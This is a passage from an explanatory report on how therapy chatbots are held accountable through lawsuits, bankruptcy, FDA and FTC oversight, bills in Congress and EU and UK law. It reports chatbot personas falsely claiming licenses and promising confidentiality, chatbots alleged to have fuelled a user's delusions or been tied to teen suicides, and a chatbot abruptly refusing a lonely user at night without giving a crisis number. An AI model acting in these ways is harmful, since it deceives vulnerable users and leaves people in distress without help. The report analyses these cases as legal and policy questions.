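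A court can act much faster when someone asks it to prevent harm. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had fueled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. About a week later, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order affected only one user, whose account OpenAI had already suspended, but it came faster than a psychology board usually acts to restrain a therapist.

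### What the companies say in their defense

OpenAI answered the Raine complaint in November 2025. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users to bypass safety measures. Product liability law recognizes misuse as a defense mainly when the maker couldn't have foreseen it, and a teenager using ChatGPT without asking his parents is foreseeable. Minors can also usually cancel their contracts. The argument would be stronger against an adult who deliberately bypassed the safety measures.

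OpenAI's argument on causation is more serious. The company said that Adam had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. If a jury accepts both points, it could reasonably decide that he might have died anyway. But a company whose chatbot has told someone to seek help 100 times has reason to suspect that the advice isn't working. A therapist whose client mentioned suicide that often would normally be expected to do more, and a jury might expect the same of a company that could see the whole conversation.

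In its free speech defense, Character.AI argued that courts have "consistently applied the First Amendment" to dismiss such suits against media and technology companies, according to AEI, a conservative think tank. In 1988, for instance, a California court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. If listeners' families could sue, musicians might avoid writing about despair. Character.AI also argued that a court order changing its chatbots would violate its users' right to talk to them.

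Osbourne recorded the same song for everyone and couldn't know who was listening, while a chatbot writes to one person and can adapt to what that person has just disclosed, which weakens the comparison with music. But judges can't simply declare that chatbot output is never speech, because many people use chatbots to read about politics, religion or their own illnesses, and they have an interest in what the government lets them read. Claims about missing age checks or crisis features avoid much of this difficulty, since a court can require these safeguards without deciding which ideas a chatbot may express.

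Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a forum whose members give each other bad advice. A company whose own model writes the advice has a much weaker claim to that protection, and Character.AI relied mainly on the First Amendment in its motion against Garcia. Section 230 might still matter for personas. If a user wrote the line claiming that THERAPIST was a licensed counselor, the platform could argue that the user provided that information. It would be hard to argue this about replies the model wrote in character.

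The companies also point to safeguards. Character.AI added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). OpenAI published a list of planned improvements on the day the Raines sued. These changes may protect future users but can't have protected anyone who died before the companies made them. In California, plaintiffs in strict liability cases may use later improvements as evidence that the earlier design was defective. Most courts restrict such evidence so that companies don't have a reason to delay repairs.

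### The 3:30 a.m. reply as a defective product

If a commercial counseling app had sent a lonely client the reply from the Brown paper, the client's lawyer could argue that the app had a design defect because it ended a distressing conversation in the middle of the night without giving a crisis number. A safer design would have been feasible, since adding a phone number to every refusal takes almost no work. The company might respond that showing a hotline to everyone who feels lonely would lead users to ignore it. That risk is real but probably small when the chatbot is ending the session anyway.

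The lawyer could decide whom to sue more easily than the accountability argument implies. The client could sue the app company and the model developer together and let them dispute their shares of liability. The app company is easier to sue because it designed and sold the finished product. A developer that supplies a sound component generally isn't liable for what another company builds with it, so OpenAI would argue that GPT-4 was such a component. If the client had instead typed a therapy prompt into ChatGPT, OpenAI would be the only company to sue. It could argue that the prompt was a misuse of ChatGPT, but the misuse was foreseeable.

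Injury and causation would be at least as hard to prove as in a malpractice suit. The chatbot in this exchange didn't encourage anything and suggested talking to a professional or a trusted person, whereas the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI allege much worse conduct.

Psychologists must not abandon clients, and a client can complain if they do. Product law has no close equivalent, because no general rule requires a product to keep working when someone needs it. A user would have to show that the app was unsafe, and a jury might see an abrupt refusal as the cautious option. A product liability claim is therefore a poor fit for the Brown psychologists' objection to how the model refused, unless the manner of refusal led to an injury.

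### Suits by state attorneys general

A state can sue without first finding an injured user. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's January 2026 suit against Character.AI as the first state action against an AI chatbot. According to Jones, Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company collected data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent, used children's personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this use. These allegations don't require the state to prove what caused anyone's death.

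Pennsylvania's May 2026 suit against Character.AI, over chatbots posing as licensed professionals, is closer to the Brown argument. The state has to show that the chatbots claimed credentials they didn't have. Character.AI can point to its disclaimers and argue that its characters are fiction written by users.

In June 2025, well before these suits, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked officials to investigate Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, alleging that their "therapy bots" falsely claimed licenses and confidentiality. The groups sent the complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and to attorneys general and mental health licensing boards in every state, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* (2025). Licensing boards therefore received a complaint about chatbots months before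 the Brown paper came out, but the most they could do was treat the chatbots as unlicensed practice.

In December 2025 a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Character Technologies, demanding better safeguards, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's office. The letter would make it harder for the companies to claim later that they hadn't been warned of the danger, though it didn't oblige them to act.

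States can ask courts to impose penalties and order changes, even to products that haven't yet hurt anyone. Penalties normally go to the state, so a user who followed bad advice from a fake counselor might help prove the state's case and still receive nothing.

### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Computing costs were probably a bigger problem than the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures from court papers showing that computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

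The lawsuits made Character.AI harder to sell. Only one of 28 potential buyers made an offer, and it was unusable (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). The company's banker said that litigation and regulatory problems had put buyers off. The threat of liability thus indirectly affected the company's owners and staff, even without a verdict.

The company then sold its business in two parts. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a statement on the company's blog, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, brand and models. Smirks and Pangs bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash and that the deal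 covers 21 million user accounts. Disney will pay $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the technology. The bankruptcy court still has to approve both sales, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the standard contract the company filed for bidders contained none of them. The contract also sold the assets "as is" and didn't count state investigations as a serious problem with them. On 20 November, the states asked the judge to exclude some sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale.

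That request matters especially to people who used the site's therapist characters. Jones quotes one such character, tested by consumer groups, as promising that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". Those conversations are now among the assets for sale. The company says the data will move to the new owner only so the platform can keep running, and that it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The bankruptcy system has appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman. A psychologist who closes a practice may also hand over records, but the duty to keep them confidential continues, and under the APA's code, psychologists must plan for the transfer in advance.

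### What injured users can still claim

A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims must file them in the bankruptcy case and wait with the other creditors. These claims are usually unsecured (not backed by a particular asset), so lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first. If a court has to decide the value of a disputed injury or death claim, federal law sends it to an ordinary federal trial court.

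Suing the new owner may not help people the platform harmed before the sale. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which the court approved, describes a proposed sale of the assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as bankruptcy law permits. If the judge approves that term, the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, will argue that it owes nothing for that earlier harm. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware has previously allowed such sales to bar claims against a buyer. The new owner could still be liable for harm it causes after taking over.

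People who never learned of the sale may still be able to sue the buyer. After General Motors went bankrupt, a federal appeals court in New York let some owners of cars with faulty ignition switches sue the new company because the old one had not given them proper notice. A court might likewise allow a suit by a family that discovers a dead teenager's chats a year from now. Objections to the sale were due by 18 November, five weeks after the filing. An earlier version of the sale rules treated silence as consent, but that clause was removed (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*).

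The two sales would bring in at most $44.7 million in cash, part of which Disney seems to have paid already, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. For example, if $20 million remained after lenders and lawyers were paid, and unsecured creditors were owed $60 million, a family with a valid $3 million claim would get $1 million.

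That figure is invented, and the real outcome is still undecided. Bot Mutiny reported that the first filings it reviewed contained no explanation of how the court would treat the lawsuits, and that unsecured creditors had no official committee to represent them. No public filing appears to establish what injury claimants will receive, or whether the company had finished paying the five families who settled. Creditors normally learn what they will receive later, when the court considers a plan for dividing the company's remaining assets.

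If Character.AI went bankrupt, claimants might still recover money from Google or an insurer. Bankruptcy's pause on lawsuits doesn't usually protect other defendants, and Google, which the Garcia suit named alongside Character.AI, can afford any judgment a jury is likely to give. Claimants would have to prove that Google shared responsibility, which the settlements did not decide. Character.AI may also have liability insurance, and bankruptcy courts often let injured people pursue a bankrupt company's insurer.

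Bankruptcy law generally lets governments continue lawsuits that protect the public, so Kentucky and Pennsylvania can probably keep seeking orders against the company. Collecting a fine would be much harder. If the platform has a new owner by January, the states may also need to demand safer chatbots from that owner.

A client injured by a bankrupt therapist can usually collect compensation more easily, because the therapist's insurer is a separate company with its own money and still has to pay valid claims up to the policy's limit. But many policies cover only claims made while the policy is active, and a therapist who stops practicing may not have bought an extension. The limit can also leave a client short. Under a typical policy, the family with the $3 million claim would also get only $1 million.

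For a chatbot user, the outcome depends much more on which company made the product. OpenAI and Google could pay large judgments without insurance. A small company selling a therapy app might have neither the money nor insurance, and few of the state chatbot laws passed in 2025 and 2026 appear to require coverage. If the company failed, its chatbot could keep talking to clients under a new owner, whereas a therapist can't sell a license.

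## Federal and international oversight up to December 2026

Lawsuits usually begin after someone has been hurt. The FDA is the main federal agency that could review a therapy chatbot before it reaches clients, because it regulates medical devices, which can include software. Whether it reviews a particular chatbot depends largely on what the company says the chatbot is for.

### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

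Under federal law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA infers that intent mainly from the company's labels, advertising and other claims. A company could therefore sell a model as a companion without FDA review, but would face extensive review if it sold the same model as a treatment for depression.

Most consumer mental health apps rely on an exemption for general wellness products. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026 (Moen, 2026, *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*). The guidance, which never mentions AI, covers low-risk products that claim to help with stress management or mental acuity, but a product that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder doesn't qualify.

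The FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some products that meet the definition of a device but that it considers low-risk, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. According to DLA Piper's *A legislative and enforcement outlook for mental health chatbots* (2025), the agency said in 2022 that it would apply this policy to software for diagnosing or treating psychiatric conditions. That summary is probably too broad, because the FDA has continued to review apps that treat such conditions.

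Critics object that companies can choose their own category. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) argues that many developers deliberately label their chatbots as wellness or companionship products, but people use them for mental health anyway. Reason's *Why does the FDA want to regulate AI wellness apps?* (2025) argues instead that many of these chatbots are useful wellness apps and not medical devices by any reasonable definition.

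Reason has a point about an app that teaches breathing exercises, but the distinction only works if users stay on one side of it. An app sold for stress doesn't become a device when a client writes at 3:30 a.m. that it is all too depressing. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, told an FDA meeting that vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

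### Whether a therapy chatbot has anything to be compared with

In the 510(k) process, which the Brown researchers suggested as a model for certification, a company must show that its product has the same intended use as an older device, called a predicate. Any differences in technology must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness.

Predicates exist for therapy software, but none are generative. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), existing rules cover digital therapeutics without AI that patients use alongside their usual care, and require software validation, hazard analysis and well-controlled clinical trials. Moen counts four psychiatric products the FDA has cleared through 510(k) since 2024. One is Motivista, which the FDA cleared in July 2026 as an addition to a clinician's care for the negative symptoms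 of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation.

A generative chatbot that doctors prescribed for depression alongside their own care might match the intended use of one of these apps, but it would probably fail the comparison of technology. The older apps deliver material that people wrote and tested in advance, while a language model can tell a client something nobody has reviewed. A reviewer would have to ask how often the chatbot misses a suicidal message, which is hardly an issue for a fixed lesson. If the company sold the chatbot without a prescription to people who have no clinician, the intended use would differ too.

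The first generative therapy chatbot would therefore almost certainly need the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks and, if it grants the request, creates a new class of device with its own rules. EndeavorRx, a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), went through this process in 2020, and the FDA later cleared some products through the 510(k) route by comparing them with devices like it.

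| Route | When it applies | What it means for a therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| General wellness | Low risk and no claim about a disease | No FDA review |
| 510(k) | A comparable device is already on sale | Probably unavailable until a first chatbot gets through |
| De Novo | A new kind of device, low or moderate risk | The likely route for the first one |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Possible for a chatbot that diagnoses and treats people alone |

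The researchers' 510(k) idea could therefore work for the second therapy chatbot but not the first. Even for the second, equivalence would be hard to judge, because two models with the same purpose and prompt can handle a crisis very differently.

Moen reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in early September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition. There was still none in November, when GAO listed challenges that included evolving regulations and unproven effectiveness. GAO mentioned two companies, without naming them, that advertise a faster FDA review. They are probably Woebot and Wysa, which DLA Piper identifies as holders of the "breakthrough device" designation.

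### The November 2025 meeting

On 6 November 2025, two weeks after the Brown paper's presentation, the FDA asked a committee of outside experts about generative AI for mental health. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) describes the main subject as a hypothetical prescription therapy chatbot for adults with major depressive disorder. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools.

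The members thought such a product could shorten waits and reach more people, but they wanted stronger evidence than companies usually have. According to the FDA minutes, they asked for trials that compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list, count how often it misses safety problems, and begin under a clinician's supervision. By that standard, the Therabot trial would be a good start but not enough for authorization.

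The FDA then asked about versions with less and less human involvement, and the committee became more worried at each step:

- Sold without a prescription to people who already have a diagnosis: worth considering only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use.
- Diagnosing and treating depression alone: much riskier, because current systems can't reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts.
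- Diagnosing and treating several "sadness-related" conditions alone: the riskiest of all.

Craven (2025) reports in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that panel members seemed shocked and at times lost for words at these questions. They were also strongly uncomfortable with any unsupervised or over-the-counter use by people aged 21 or younger. RAND surveyed roughly the same age group and found that nearly one in five had already asked a chatbot for this kind of help without a prescription or a clinician.

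Clinicians who sent written comments mostly opposed using AI in place of licensed professionals, according to AGG's *Paranoid Android*. One of their reasons was that AI can't take on duties such as mandated reporting, the legal requirement to tell the authorities about suspected abuse.

### Who would answer for an authorized chatbot

One committee member, Dr. Clarkson, raised nearly the same question as the Brown researchers by asking whether developers, clinicians or patients would be responsible once an AI device was on the market. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work on Therabot, said developers should bear most of the responsibility when the tool itself causes harm, though misuse by others complicates this. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, thought that in practice the organizations that deploy the software are usually liable, because technology companies have nothing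 like malpractice arrangements.

Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, proposed treating chatbots more like clinicians. Reviewers would assess the development team and read transcripts or simulated sessions, professional organizations might issue something like a license, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Her proposal resembles the Brown researchers' certification idea but is modeled on professional licensing instead of device law, and reviewers would at least see what the chatbot writes to clients.

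Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that authorization could make things worse for injured people, because companies might use it as a shield. His concern has some legal basis. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that full premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, blocks most state-law injury claims against a device's maker. Under a 1996 ruling, makers of devices cleared through 510(k) generally don't get this protection, and the law is less settled for devices granted De Novo authorization. Full premarket approval could therefore make a chatbot safer but leave the people it does injure with fewer legal rights.

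Federal device law can also override state requirements that differ from the FDA's. If the FDA authorized a chatbot to treat depression on its own, its maker might argue that Illinois could no longer ban it. Maine avoided some of this conflict by exempting AI that federal health officials have authorized.

### A discussion paper and a pilot

The FDA's main public response came on 18 August 2026, when it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on such devices in general. The paper isn't guidance. According to the FDA's page for it, it makes no policy changes and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Moen wrote as late as September that nothing had followed the meeting, apparently overlooking the paper.

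Under the FDA's discussion paper, risk would depend on how much the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that this leaves open the initial question of which generative AI functions are devices at all. This is the most important question for a chatbot that offers support without claiming to treat anything.

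One of the paper's ideas that could affect accountability is a "competency-based assessment", which MedTech Dive says is inspired by how physicians are evaluated, through exams, supervision and public reporting. It is the closest the FDA has come to treating software as a practitioner. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some lawyers doubt that the agency has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, since states have traditionally licensed those duties.

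The other idea concerns companies that build on someone else's model. The finished product's maker would have to evaluate the whole device, and the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model. The app company would therefore answer to the regulator, whereas the Brown paper left open who would. A small company may struggle to answer for a model that another company can change overnight, so the FDA also asked how device makers could detect and respond to such updates.

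The paper asks whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Abrams had warned the agency against this, saying it too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Monitoring might still catch failures that no trial would find, such as a user gradually becoming delusional over weeks of conversation. But staff would have to read the reports, and Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could do that.

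The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Formal policy may be months or years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and finished its key guidance years later. The agency has also put guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments on its "under construction" list, which does not imply a publication date.

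The FDA has let one AI therapist reach patients without authorization. Under a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), companies can ask the agency not to enforce certain rules, including premarket authorization, while they collect data on how their products perform. One participant, Limbic, offers Medicare patients with depression or anxiety 20-minute CBT phone sessions with an AI voice agent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*.

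The pilot has real safeguards. According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, it admits at most ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, requires that products pose no serious risk and be for use under a clinician's supervision, and requires additional consent from patients. A clinician oversees Limbic's service, so a patient harmed by careless supervision could report a licensed person. The pilot is closer to the Illinois idea of a responsible professional than to offering the public an unsupervised chatbot, although Illinois wouldn't allow the AI to conduct the session.

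### What the FDA can do for a harmed user

Of the five functions, the FDA is best at the first (control before anyone gets hurt) and the fourth (power to stop). It can keep an unauthorized device off the market and seek recalls and court orders. It can also set a standard through the rules for a class of device, but it hasn't yet written such rules for therapy chatbots.

Patients can report problems with a device to the FDA, and makers of authorized devices must report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA uses these reports to look for dangerous products. It doesn't decide individual complaints or compensate anyone.

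The FDA has barely used its powers in this area. As of August 2025, it hadn't acted against any mental health chatbot, according to DLA Piper, which doubted enforcement would come soon because the agency had lost so many staff. Commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT currently fall outside its jurisdiction, MedTech Dive reports. A person who typed a therapy prompt into one and got the 3:30 a.m. reply could write to the FDA, but the agency would probably see no device to investigate.

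### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader reach because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not the product is a medical device. A company that tells users its chatbot is a licensed counselor is an obvious target. The APA raised its concerns with the FTC in December 2024, and consumer groups filed their complaint about "therapy bots" six months later.

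In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, focused on children and teenagers. It ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and reduce harm, how they enforce age limits, and what they do with personal information. Legis1, a legislative news service, lists the companies as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. They include the makers of some of the most widely used general-purpose chatbots, but no company that specializes in therapy apps.

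The commission used section 6(b) of its founding law, which lets it demand documents for a study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. DLA Piper notes that the results could support enforcement later. Eleven months after the inquiry began, the Congressional Research Service described the requests for information but no findings or penalties. An earlier 6(b) study, on social media and video streaming companies, took almost four years from the first orders to the final report.

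Two older FTC cases suggest what an order against a therapy chatbot might look like. DoNotPay advertised an AI service as "the world's first robot lawyer". An order the FTC finalized in 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and stop claiming that its service performed like a human lawyer unless it had evidence. BetterHelp, which connects clients with human therapists online, paid $7.8 million in 2023 over sharing health data with advertisers, and the money went to customer refunds.

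The first order would fit a persona like Character.AI's THERAPIST well, and the second shows that users can sometimes get money back. But refunds don't pay for injuries or help people who used a free chatbot. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also made it harder for the FTC to win refunds in court.

The FTC enforces a standard against deception, takes complaints, has some power to stop a company, and occasionally provides limited compensation. Its complaint process is weaker than a licensing board's because it doesn't resolve individual complaints. The FTC doesn't control who may offer a chatbot, and it would have difficulty acting against a company that described its product honestly but delivered bad counseling.

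### Bills in Congress

The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 report described at least eight chatbot bills, most of them about minors. Several are easy to confuse because they share all or part of a name.

| Bill | Main provision |
|---|---|
| GUARD Act (S. 3062, H.R. 8623) | Age checks, and disclosures that the chatbot is neither human nor a licensed professional |
| CHAT Act (S. 2714, H.R. 7218) | Parental controls for minors' use of companion chatbots |
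| CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | Parental controls and disclosure to minors |
| CHATBOT Act (H.R. 7985) | No output implying that a chatbot has a professional license |
| SAFE BOTs Act (H.R. 6489) | Disclosure and crisis referrals for minors |
| KIDS Act (H.R. 7757) | Similar disclosures and referrals |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) | No profiling of minors or training on their data |

The bill closest to the Brown argument is H.R. 7985, which protects adults too. It would bar a company in fields such as health care, finance and law from letting its chatbot imply that the chatbot is licensed or that a licensed person has checked its answers. The Congressional Research Service describes the bill as applying to entities "operating in certain sectors". An entertainment company could argue that it isn't in the health care sector, even if one of its characters claims to be a counselor. If the final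 text allowed that argument, the bill would not cover such characters, although they illustrate the problem best.

Two of the bills have made some progress. A Senate committee has reported the GUARD Act, and on 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to Legis1. The full Senate and the House must still pass each bill in identical form, and the president must sign it. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

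Even if all these bills passed, they would mostly add standards of conduct. None of the provisions in the table provides for anything like a licensing board's investigation of a user's complaint, or for compensating an adult who got bad counseling. The AI LEAD Act's product liability rules come closer to providing compensation.

The disclosures that several of the bills require may also do less than legislators hope. The Congressional Research Service warns that users can become so used to labels that they ignore them, and cites research suggesting that constant reminders may pose mental health risks for vulnerable people. A lonely person who is told every few minutes that they are talking to a machine might feel worse. A single clear notice that the chatbot has no license avoids most of that problem.

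### Federal attempts to override the states

State statutes matter more because there is so little federal law, and some federal officials have tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year freeze on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze that July.

President Trump tried again to limit state AI laws in December 2025, with an executive order. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order also called for a national law that would override conflicting state rules, but not those on child safety. In March 2026 the White House released a National Policy Framework for AI, which the National Law Review compares with the FDA's more cautious approach.

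An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress can override a state statute by passing a law, and a court can block one that violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. States seem to have understood this and went on regulating AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). In August the Congressional Research Service still listed leaving chatbots to the states as one of Congress's options, though it said differing rules could burden companies.

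If Congress passed an override that exempted child safety, many protections for minors in the companion chatbot laws would probably survive. Illinois's ban on AI therapy would be more vulnerable, because it mainly concerns what companies may offer to people of all ages. Ordinary product liability suits might still go ahead if the override covered only laws written specifically for AI, but much would depend on the wording. An override without a federal replacement would widen the accountability gap by removing complaint offices and rights to sue that people in some states now have.

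### The European Union

The European Union has put more of the five functions into law, though not through a single body. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The duty covers general-purpose chatbots and companions as well as therapy apps, unless the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

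People can complain to a national market surveillance authority if they think a company has broken the act, without having to show that they were injured. But the disclosure rule doesn't set standards for counseling, so a chatbot that identifies itself as AI complies with the rule even if it then turns a client away. Stricter rules apply to AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. As in the United States, whether software is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, so a company that makes no medical claims can usually avoid those rules too.

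The EU goes further on compensation. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It settles several points that American courts are still arguing about:

- Software is a product, including AI systems, whether the user downloads it or reaches it online.
- Injury includes medically recognized damage to psychological health.
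- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.
- If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely.

The directive also allows claims against the maker of a defective component, which could include the developer of the model inside an app. A user would therefore have better prospects than the American plaintiffs, but still couldn't claim for a night of distress without medically recognized damage. No court has applied the new rules to a chatbot because they haven't taken effect yet, and the 1985 directive will still cover older products.

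### The United Kingdom

The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also relies on the maker's intended purpose. In 2023 Limbic, the company now in the FDA's pilot, obtained UK device certification for a chatbot that collects information from people seeking talking therapy and helps clinicians assess them. The chatbot does not provide therapy itself.

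The MHRA regulates medical devices before sale and can remove unsafe ones, and patients can report problems through its Yellow Card scheme. Like the FDA, it doesn't award compensation, and a chatbot sold as a companion can fall outside its rules. At a conference in October 2026, officials from both agencies discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

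The difference in accountability between therapists and chatbots is also smaller in the UK, because the law reserves titles such as "clinical psychologist" for registered professionals but lets anyone use the title of psychotherapist or counselor. Many practitioners belong to voluntary professional bodies that hear complaints and can expel members, but an expelled counselor can keep seeing clients.
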